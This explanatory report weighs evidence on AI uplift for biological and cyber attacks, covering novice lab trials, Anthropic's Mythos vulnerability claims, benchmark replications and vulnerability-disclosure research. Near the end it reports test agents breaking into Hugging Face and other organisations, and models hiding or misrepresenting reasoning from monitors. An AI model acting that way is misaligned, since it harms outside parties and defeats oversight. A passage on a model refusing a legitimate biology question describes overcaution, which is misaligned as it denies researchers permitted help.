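The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four main tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models reached the step.

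Because so few people finished, the team afterwards pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to the AI models made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access could therefore have modestly lowered the chance of success, had no effect, or multiplied it by as much as 2.6. The researchers put the chance that the models helped at about 85%.

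Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because novices learn manual skills better by watching than by reading. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models became somewhat less confident in them, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped.

### What the trial leaves open

This trial is the best direct evidence for the critics' view that a chatbot does not turn a beginner into a virologist. It rules out the most alarming claim, that the models remove the main obstacle, at least for the models of mid-2025 and the people in the trial. If the models had done so, far more than four people would have finished.

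The trial is much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues calculated that, because so few participants in either group succeeded, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks, which would mean a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result.

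The trial also left out parts of the problem that critics consider important. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did not combine the tasks into one continuous project. An attacker's task would be harder in these respects. But an attacker might also have more than eight weeks, some training in biology or more skill at using AI, and the researchers warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

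The trial's results on tacit knowledge are mixed. Growing cells requires sterile technique and a trained eye, and the researchers had expected beginners to struggle. More than half of those without a model succeeded, which supports Jia's view that people can learn some manual skills quickly. But very few mastered the whole sequence in eight weeks.

A November 2026 reanalysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, suggests that critics have blamed the wrong obstacle for some of these failures. It examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials as choosing correctly. But many of those 56 had requested a mix of right and wrong pieces of DNA, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a workable plan for their last attempt, and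 12 of them succeeded.

So among people with a workable plan, the success rate in the laboratory may have been as high as 41%, which still means that more than half failed. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That is an upper estimate, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been better at laboratory work.

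The reanalysis matters for the dispute because improving a model can fix bad advice more easily than poor lab technique. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and give better answers to badly worded questions. But this doesn't show how many more people would now succeed, and nobody appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models. Critics who cite the 2025 result today have to assume that better advice would make little difference in the lab.

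### Stronger models and skilled users

Models already help beginners a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had scores from experts using the internet for four of the sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

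The Virology Capabilities Test asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports average scores of 22% for leading experts and 28% for novices with models, while recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities. If test scores translated directly into laboratory results, beginners in the Active Site trial, who could use o3, should have done far better.

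Newer models also have trouble with laboratory judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked what the researchers should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. The tasks came from drug discovery and genomics, where the aim is to find something new. Copying a known pathogen depends less on discovery, so these scores are only limited reassurance.

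The answer may differ again for people who already have training. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1, the lower threshold, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain and use weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and expert teams. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In a tabletop exercise, teams of generalist biologists using the model outperformed teams of specialists. In July, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same two ratings.

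1a3orn records that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the US Congress in 2023 that he saw a substantial risk that AI systems would be able to fill in all the missing steps in making a biological weapon within two to three years, unless companies added safeguards. In 2025, the Active Site trial found that models still gave beginners wrong advice. In 2026, Anthropic believed that its best model could help skilled attackers but not replace the world's leading specialists. The forecast looks premature for beginners, and it is hard to judge for experts because outsiders have mostly had to rely on Anthropic's own account.

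The thresholds have also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 once covered models that assisted moderately resourced teams with expert support. The revised text requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. Even if it was meant as one, a model could meet the old description but not the new one, so a finding that a model has not reached CB-2 is less reassuring than it sounds.

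Some of the concern has shifted from chatbots to models trained directly on genetic data. In August 2026, Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reported that such models had generated complete working genomes for 16 bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and might one day help treat infections, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Because these genomes did not exist before, the result weakens the argument that AI only repeats what is already online, but it does little to counter the argument about laboratory skill, since experts built and tested the viruses. Drew Endy, a Stanford synthetic biologist quoted in Enikos' *New York Times*, thinks current chatbots have a relatively limited effect on biological risk but that specialised models could change that.

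### What restrictions cost biologists

When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, it blocked almost all biology queries. It argued that sophisticated attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. That is a reason to use broad filters, but they also block ordinary researchers.

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a researcher asking several models how a method for removing human cells from clinical samples works. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while four leading open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist scored the best of these answers at 85% and the older Claude Opus 5's answer at 75%. This was one question with one judge, so it is weak evidence about which models are best. But it is hard to dismiss as an example of the harm a refusal can do, because the refusal hindered a legitimate user while anyone willing to switch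 models could still get an answer.

Some scientists also told the New York Times that tighter limits could slow medical work such as drug discovery. The size of any slowdown is as poorly measured as the danger the limits are supposed to reduce. On this evidence, a restriction on a few dangerous subjects is easier to defend than one on biology in general.

### Toxic molecules, viral genomes and disguised proteins

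Researchers in specialised fields can withhold narrower things, and three cases show how differently this can work. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, published a short paper warning that drug-discovery software could be misused. They had changed a model that normally avoids toxic molecules so that it looked for them instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including known nerve agents. The team kept the list of molecules private.

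The chemist Derek Lowe doubted that the finding added much danger, because anyone wanting to cause harm could more easily make a known nerve agent. This is the substitution argument in its strongest form. The team had only predicted the molecules' toxicity and had made none of them. Withholding the list also did little harm to other scientists' work, since the warning did not depend on it. But the paper spread the idea, and a competent group could still generate its own list.

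Evo 2, one of the models behind the bacteriophage genomes, was released in 2025 with open weights. Its developers left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, so the model handled such viruses poorly. Critics objected that anyone could undo this by training it further on viral genomes, many of which are public, and later experiments restored some of the missing ability. The omission still raises the skill and effort that misuse requires, which may deter beginners. It also makes the original model less useful to people studying human viruses, including those working on vaccines.

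Microsoft researchers reported in Science in 2025 that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the software DNA suppliers use to check orders sometimes missed them. They worked with suppliers and others on a fix before publishing. They then described the problem openly but put the sensitive data and code under tiered access, with stricter conditions for riskier material and an independent biosecurity organisation deciding who could see what.

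Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, criticised the defence more than the secrecy. He thought that the test was weak, that the repaired software still failed too often, and that biosecurity should rely less on checks at the point of sale. If he is right, tiered access protects details of one weakness while others remain. Tiered access also requires scientists to apply to a gatekeeper before they can check the full results.

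Even so, the argument that the information is already public is weaker here than for a chatbot's answers. The withheld material included new designs that had got past a defence that was already in use, and an attacker could not look them up. Qualified researchers could also apply for them, an option outside academics lacked when OpenAI first withheld GPT-2.

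## Cyber risk: the dispute over Claude Mythos

Claims about computer security are easier to check than claims about biological weapons. Anyone with the code can confirm a reported flaw, software makers publish their fixes, and researchers can safely try an attack on their own machines. But most people who doubted Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview could not use the model. They tested other models on the few flaws Anthropic had described, or relied on reports from organisations with access.

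### What Anthropic claimed

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A vulnerability is a flaw that an intruder could use, and an exploit is a working way to use it. Besides the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, the company described a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw.

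Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected similar models to spread soon, perhaps to people less committed to using them safely, and wanted defenders to fix the most important software first. It hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

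Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected that a single company was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. Anthropic has limited staff and expertise, and people who depend on a hospital or power grid it overlooked had no say in the decision. This objection becomes stronger the more capable Mythos is.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a simple search method. Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and told Mythos, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. They had each copy of the model focus on a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain bugs. The copy read the code, ran the program to test for suspected bugs and wrote a report. Another copy then checked whether the reported flaw was real and important. About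 a thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and yielded several dozen findings, including the 27-year-old flaw.

Outsiders could check very little of this. At the time of the announcement, software makers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, and describing the rest would have helped attackers. Anthropic published hashes for some of the unrepaired flaws. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can repeat the computation and see whether the strings match. Carlini and colleagues concede that a match proves Anthropic had the file when it published the hash, but not that the file described a real flaw.

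Anthropic claimed that Mythos was much better than earlier models at both finding flaws and building exploits. The claim about exploits matters more for judging the restriction. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Claude Opus 4.6, which was already publicly available, found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked but could seldom turn them into attacks. Given flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's other defences, so these were not complete attacks on Firefox users. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the ability to build exploits as one of the main reasons for restricting Mythos.

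### Small models and selected code

Sceptics relied heavily on tests by AISLE, a start-up with its own AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, and therefore a commercial interest in showing that this work didn't require Mythos. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's Stanislav Fort, describes how the company isolated the code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased and gave that code to eight smaller models, most of them with open weights.

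One flaw was in the operating system FreeBSD, which copied data from the network into a fixed-size space without checking that it would fit. All eight models detected it, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments). The OpenBSD flaw is subtler because it appears only when a number grows so large that it wraps around and a seemingly impossible condition becomes true. One model, GPT-OSS-120b, worked it out completely, and another came close. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, rated the OpenBSD code as robust.

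Some people overstated these results. Schneier on Security wrote that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's published examples, and The Decoder ran the story under a headline about the myth of Mythos crumbling. But AISLE had selected the relevant code for the models and explained what the code did. In its OpenBSD prompt, AISLE even asked about numbers wrapping around, which is the key to the flaw.

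Picking out the relevant code for a model removes most of the work of searching. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (short, self-contained pieces of code) and one of them contains a serious flaw. A model that receives only that function has to assess one piece of code. If it instead checks all 10,000 and wrongly reports a flaw in 5% of the sound ones, it will produce about 500 false alarms, which somebody has to sort through to find the real flaw.

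The models AISLE tested would probably have done worse than that. A reader, Chase Brower, tried one of them on the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions of the code. They found the flaw in the original every time, but also reported one in the repaired version in 12 of 18 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in every run. A model that reports flaws in almost any code will also report the real ones, so the eight-out-of-eight result is weaker evidence than it appears.

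Fort replied that a good system around the model can narrow the search and discard mistakes, and that this system matters more than the model. The same argument supports buying AISLE's product, but he published the full transcripts and added the unflattering test to his own article.

AISLE's earlier work supports Fort better than the replications do. Since mid-2025, its system had found flaws in heavily checked software, including all 12 in one security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. These flaws were previously unknown, so nobody could have told the system where they were. The system used a range of models, including some of Anthropic's, which Fort says did not consistently do better than the others.

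AISLE's tests provide much less evidence about exploits. Fort asked the models how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, and they gave plausible plans but did not have to carry them out. Every detail of an exploit must be right for it to work on a real machine, and building one usually means running it, seeing it fail and working out why. A written plan can overlook a detail that would make the attack fail. The same difference between a written plan and a laboratory result came up in the studies of biological risk.

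The FreeBSD exploit had one such detail. The full attack was too large for the space available, so Mythos delivered it in pieces. When Fort described the problem to the smaller models, none proposed that solution, though several suggested others, which AISLE did not test. Fort wrote that his experiments did not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw by themselves.

### The same flaws in whole files

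Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a test closer to Anthropic's method. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability, eight times per model. Three were leading commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and Semgrep classed the other two as open-source. None gave a completely correct answer about either flaw. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs. GPT-5.4 came closest on the FreeBSD flaw, naming the right function and part of the cause in two runs.

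The models did far better when Semgrep gave them only the faulty function. All three commercial models then recognised the FreeBSD flaw in every run, and Opus 4.6 and the open Qwen 3.6-plus each fully explained the OpenBSD flaw once. The claim that other models missed both flaws is therefore true only of the first half of the experiment.

Eight runs are also too few to show that a model cannot find a flaw. A model that finds the flaw in one run out of ten on average would miss it in all eight runs about 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43), but would almost certainly find it in a hundred runs. Anthropic ran Mythos about a thousand times on OpenBSD, although it spread those runs over many files. Semgrep's test therefore does not show what the public models would have found with the same budget.

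Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* gave the sceptics more support. Vidoc, another company that sells tools for finding flaws, had Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each divide a file into parts, then set a separate copy of the model to examine each part. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, and GPT-5.4 in none. Both found the FreeBSD flaw every time. Neither got more than a partial answer on the flaws in FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

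The public model Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs but found it in all three of Vidoc's. This supports Fort's view that the surrounding system matters a great deal, but the choice of model matters too, since GPT-5.4 failed with Vidoc's system. Vidoc had the advantage of starting with files it knew to be faulty. It also did not report how many false alarms came from the other 41 parts of the FreeBSD file, and it did not try to build an exploit.

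The sceptics are right that people who organised the work well could already find some of these flaws with public models. Anthropic had not denied this, and Carlini and colleagues advised companies without access to Mythos to start searching with Opus 4.6 and similar models. They expected many of these companies to find hundreds of vulnerabilities. An attacker could follow the same advice, so restricting Mythos could only partly limit the ability to find flaws.

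### How many reports were wrong?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes the AI industry, objected that Anthropic had given no false-positive rate. Without one, readers could not tell how often Mythos reported flaws that did not exist, or how much human work went into the thousands of findings.

Anthropic reported that its contractors reviewed 198 vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, and to within one level in 98%. These figures measure only agreement about severity, and only for reports that had already passed Anthropic's own sorting, so they do not show how many mistakes the sorting removed. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless estimated that, if these results held for the remaining findings, Anthropic had identified more than a thousand further critical vulnerabilities.

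There is good reason to believe the researchers' findings about errors in how programs use memory, the kind of flaw they concentrated on. Software can automatically confirm that such an error occurs, and the researchers said they had not yet found a false alarm in FFmpeg. Other flaws, such as a website letting one customer see another's records, do not make a program crash and are harder to confirm.

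Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that tried the model under Project Glasswing, said that the model produced fewer hedged findings and that it took less work to decide which ones to fix. It attributed this partly to the model's skill with exploits, because a report with a working demonstration is easy to believe.

In August, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) provided an outside test of how well models find one narrow class of flaw, where a web application lets users reach records that are not theirs. Human reviewers had confirmed 144 such flaws in four programs. Mythos found 20 of them (13.9%), and 80% of its reports were correct. Claude Opus 5, which was publicly available, found 38.2%, and 76.5% of its reports were correct.

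The comparison was unfair because Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's own security product, which searches for many kinds of flaw at once. An AI model also judged its answers, while fixed rules judged the others. Semgrep found that the share of flaws one OpenAI model caught varied by a factor of 6.5 depending on the surrounding software. Finding 20 real flaws at 80% accuracy implies only about 25 reports, too few to substitute for the missing accuracy rate on Anthropic's thousands of findings. Khlaaf's objection therefore still holds for the April announcement.

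### What organisations with access found

cURL, a program for transferring data over the internet, gave the sceptics their best example from real use. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, reported the results of a Mythos scan, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) discusses in a review of the public evidence. The scan found one low-severity vulnerability and produced four false positives. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos did noticeably better than the AI tools that had searched cURL before.

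cURL was a very hard test. It is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, and it offers attackers fewer ways in than a browser does. That helps explain the low count. But if earlier AI tools had left Mythos almost nothing to find, those tools must already have been good, which is what the sceptics were claiming.

Stenberg has also written that AI tends to find bugs that no user ever ran into, which often makes the reports less important. This is only partly reassuring for security, because attackers deliberately create conditions that ordinary users never meet.

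The result for Firefox was the opposite. Its maker, Mozilla, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 and credited 271 of them (64%) to Mythos. However, Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla 112 bugs found with Opus 4.6, all of them genuine. Opus 4.6 might have found many of the 271 if it had been given as much computing time as Mythos. The count is strong evidence that Mythos was useful to defenders, but much weaker evidence that they needed it to find these bugs.

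The wider figures have the same problem. Serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, according to Epoch AI. But Anthropic was then offering up to $100 million of free use, so people were searching much harder. Epoch AI concluded that it was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It thought the model's advantages were probably more in raising fewer false alarms and ranking flaws by importance.

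*Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports a more direct comparison of the models by XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing and had early access from Anthropic. XBOW set the models to attack web applications with known vulnerabilities and counted a success only when a model proved it could exploit the flaw. Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. Its lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was smaller.

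Mythos also cost much more to run. At equal cost it was not the best choice on XBOW's tests, because a cheaper model could make more attempts. When XBOW asked whether various scripts were safe to run against a customer's site, Mythos was right 77.8% of the time and Opus 4.6 81.2%. XBOW sells a system built around models, so it has an interest in finding that a model needs a good one. The cost result is still relevant to withholding Mythos, because an attacker without it could make up some of the difference by running a cheaper model for longer.

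### From a known flaw to a working attack

Extra attempts helped much less with building exploits for well-defended software. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 past flaws in V8, the engine that runs programs from web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The models received a description of each flaw and the code that repaired it, so the test measured how far they could get from a known flaw towards a working attack, not whether they could find flaws.

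Each model had three attempts at every flaw, with up to 300 steps per attempt. The graders were programs that checked for 16 separate achievements, from reaching the faulty code to making the computer run code of the attacker's choosing. They used secret values that changed each time, so a model could not pass by claiming success or by copying an earlier answer. In the main version of the test, the four models that got furthest achieved the following, by number of flaws:

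| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained partial control inside V8's protective barrier | Got past the barrier | Ran code of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

When the researchers added coaching messages during the attempts, Mythos reached the top level on 16 flaws. GPT-5.5 reached it on one flaw using OpenAI's coding tool. The Decoder reported 21 flaws for Mythos and two for GPT-5.5, based on the test's online leaderboard. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, credits GPT-5.5 with two as well. Mythos is far ahead on all of these counts, though the original paper supports only 16 to 18 flaws for Mythos and at most one for GPT-5.5.

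This is the best evidence that Anthropic was withholding something the public did not already have. But the test has limits. It covers one piece of software, and Chrome has a further barrier between V8 and the rest of the computer. Mythos cost an average of $204 per attempt, four times as much as GPT-5.5, and Lee and Brumley had access to it under a collaboration agreement. Some of its success may also come from memory, since Carlini and colleagues noticed it sometimes referred to published guides when exploiting old flaws in Linux. However, the other models had presumably learned from much of the same public material and were far less successful.

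In May, Schneier on Security's widely read *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) suggested that there was no gap between the two models. It cited an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and pointed out that GPT-5.5 was generally available. Epoch AI's explanation is that some evaluations used an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the partners in Project Glasswing received a stronger version in April. It adds that several of the tests were too easy to separate the two models, because both scored near the maximum.

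According to Epoch AI, AISI tested the April version on Cooling Tower, a simulated computer network where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed in all ten. Ten attempts per model is a small sample. If Mythos were no better than one of the others, and three successes fell at random among the two models' 20 attempts, all three would go to Mythos about 11% of the time. The result is convincing mainly because it agrees with ExploitBench.

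Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber tests, most of which measure skill with exploits, into one index. It estimated that the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend for AI models (90% interval of three to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months).

Defenders also need to write exploits less often than they need to find flaws. Fort, who thought the case for restricting Mythos was overstated, accepted that Anthropic's exploits were sophisticated and that much defensive work does not require building them. Attackers can study a newly published patch, work out which flaw it fixes, and write an exploit to use against anyone who has not installed it. Carlini and colleagues described Mythos completing one such exploit in under a day for less than $2,000. Withholding the ability to write exploits is therefore easier to justify than withholding the ability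 to find flaws.

### What the release of Fable 5 shows

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public form of Mythos 5, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. The company said Mythos 5 was modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview. A sceptic could reasonably ask why a danger that justified a closed programme in April was acceptable by June.

In April, Anthropic had announced that a wider release would depend on safeguards, and Fable 5 had them. The June release therefore does not show that Anthropic invented the danger.

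It does raise the question of whether Anthropic could have offered a filtered Mythos from the start. In April, it planned to test new safeguards on a less capable Opus model first. This was sensible if the filters were untested, because anyone who got round them on Mythos would have had access to its full abilities. But outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards needed nine weeks.

The repairs were probably not finished when Fable 5 came out. Anthropic allowed itself up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing the details, so the limit for a flaw reported on 7 April was 20 August. If many of the flaws that had justified the restriction were still open, the public's safety depended more on the filters working than on defenders having used their head start.

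The lack of an obvious disaster after June does not settle the dispute either, because good filters would have prevented one whether the unfiltered model was extremely or only slightly dangerous. Sceptics had a cleaner comparison in GPT-5.5, whose public release in the spring caused no catastrophe. That is evidence against the claim that any model near this level would cause immediate chaos, but it is weaker evidence about Mythos, because GPT-5.5 was much worse at building exploits.

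In October, Anthropic expanded its verification programme to three levels of access and moved the Glasswing members into it. Security professionals could now apply for the level that suited their work. This partly addresses the complaint that Anthropic had hand-picked the defenders, although the company still decides who qualifies.

### Break-ins by the developers' own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated the attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. The models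 included Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7.

In these incidents, the agents attacked real organisations without being told to, which makes it hard to maintain that the danger is imaginary. The incidents are stronger evidence of what the models can do than a benchmark or a company's description of its own product. However, they do not measure how much a model would help a criminal, because the agents had the resources of a major developer.

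The incidents provide less support for withholding models from the public. Mills, writing for Axios on 24 November 2026, reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most shocking safety events, including the attack on Hugging Face. The developers were already withholding those models but failed to isolate and supervise them properly. Opus 4.7 was a public model, so unreleased models were not the only ones able to break into outside systems.

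Mills drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. They partly blamed reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests and so can also reward it for cheating. They also said some models hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or misrepresented it. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

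Most of these people are anonymous and outsiders cannot test the models, so readers cannot verify the details, but the companies' replies are consistent with the general account. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

None of this makes a public release safer. People who mean to cause harm could get a widely available model, and the developers could still have accidents. But a rule covering only what companies release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

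## Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

The argument that publication helps defenders more than attackers comes from computer security, where people have debated since the 1990s whether to publish software flaws. Its supporters say secrecy protects software poorly, because attackers will find the flaws anyway. Publication warns users and puts pressure on software makers, who can ignore a private report more easily than a public one.

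AI researchers have applied this reasoning to things other than software flaws, such as text generators. Whether it still works there depends on what defenders can do with the information.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and Swire's model

The argument's oldest basis is a rule for designing ciphers that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. The modern form of the rule is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Users can easily replace a leaked key, but not the whole design. The security company Sophos invoked the rule in 2023, after researchers reported five vulnerabilities in TETRA, a police and emergency radio system whose designers had kept its encryption methods secret. Sophos advised companies never to rely on trade secrecy to make encryption safer.

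Critics of withholding research sometimes stretch Kerckhoffs's principle too far. Kerckhoffs wanted designers to build systems that would stay secure even if their workings were exposed. This does not imply that exposing a system that lacks such security makes anyone safer. The principle also concerns systems meant to protect something, whereas a model that writes fake news is more like a tool for attackers.

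*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) offered a more general account. It started from two slogans that cannot both be right in every case: "there is no security through obscurity", popular with computer-security experts, and the wartime "loose lips sink ships". It sorted cases into four types by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The examples in the table are only illustrations.

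| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: a street map | Open source: the code of a widely used program |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the location of land mines | Information sharing: details of an attack still under way |

Swire thought computer security often differs from military security because attackers can easily try again. An army that finds a hidden minefield by walking into it suffers heavy casualties. A hacker can buy a copy of a program and attack it at home thousands of times, learning a little from each failure, so a secret weakness is unlikely to stay secret. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), Swire's model includes a variable, *L*, for how much an attacker learns from each attack. Swire ranked such factors only as high or low, so the model cannot produce a numerical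 answer.

The open-source camp assumes that disclosure barely helps attackers, improves the design of defences and spreads those defences to other people. Swire did not fully agree, because he thought at least one of these assumptions often fails. Disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, nobody can reach them without also reaching attackers, and nobody can order them to act. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic tried to reach defenders privately, but it could reach only some of them.

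### What happened when people disclosed flaws

The evidence on repairs favours disclosure. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, studied how quickly software makers release patches. A 2005 version of their work concluded that early disclosure of a flaw led makers to release patches sooner, and that makers moved faster when the disclosure came from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports. Another study found that companies lost market value when vulnerabilities in their products were disclosed, which gives them a reason to release patches quickly.

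The effect on attacks is harder to predict. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, modelled an attacker who chooses targets at random. If a fraction *n* of computers has a flaw and a fraction *θ* of their owners have installed the patch, each attempt succeeds with probability *n*(1 − *θ*). An attacker who makes *k* attempts can therefore expect

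profit = *ρkn*(1 − *θ*) − *C*₀ − *ck*,

where *ρ* is the value of each success, *C*₀ is the one-off cost of building or obtaining an exploit and *c* is the cost of each attempt.

Disclosure affects several of these terms. More attackers learn about the flaw, and an exploit may become easier to develop, but some users also protect themselves, which lowers *n*. A patch raises *θ* but gives attackers a clue about what to exploit. For example, suppose half of all computers have the flaw. Before the patch, 1,000 attempts would yield about 500 successes. If 80% of the owners of affected computers install the patch, that number falls to 100. If only 10% do, it falls only to 450, and attackers may also have an exploit that was easier to develop.

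To find out which effects were stronger, the researchers used honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so attacks were easy to identify. They recorded traffic to 14 honeypots during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched it to 328 flaws chosen at random from a public database.

Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell rapidly. This is good evidence for critics of publication restrictions, since attackers were already using some secret flaws and publication did not cause a lasting increase in attacks. But when a software maker patched a flaw that had not been public, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, though they slowly rose again.

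The study drew all of its flaws from a database of disclosed vulnerabilities, so the "secret" ones were flaws that somebody would soon publish. It cannot show what happens to flaws that stay secret for many years. There were also few "secret" flaws, 38 in the first period and only five in the last. Honeypots do not capture attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and two decades have passed since the study. Automatic updates now spread patches faster, but attackers can also use AI to turn a patch into an exploit faster.

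Publishing a flaw is also different from publishing a working attack. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports on a study in which Kenna Security, a security company, and the Cyentia Institute examined 473 exploited vulnerabilities. The study found that when exploit code came out before a patch, criminals got a head start, and the publicity did not make companies treat the problem as more urgent. This goes against the claim that public pressure makes up for the risk.

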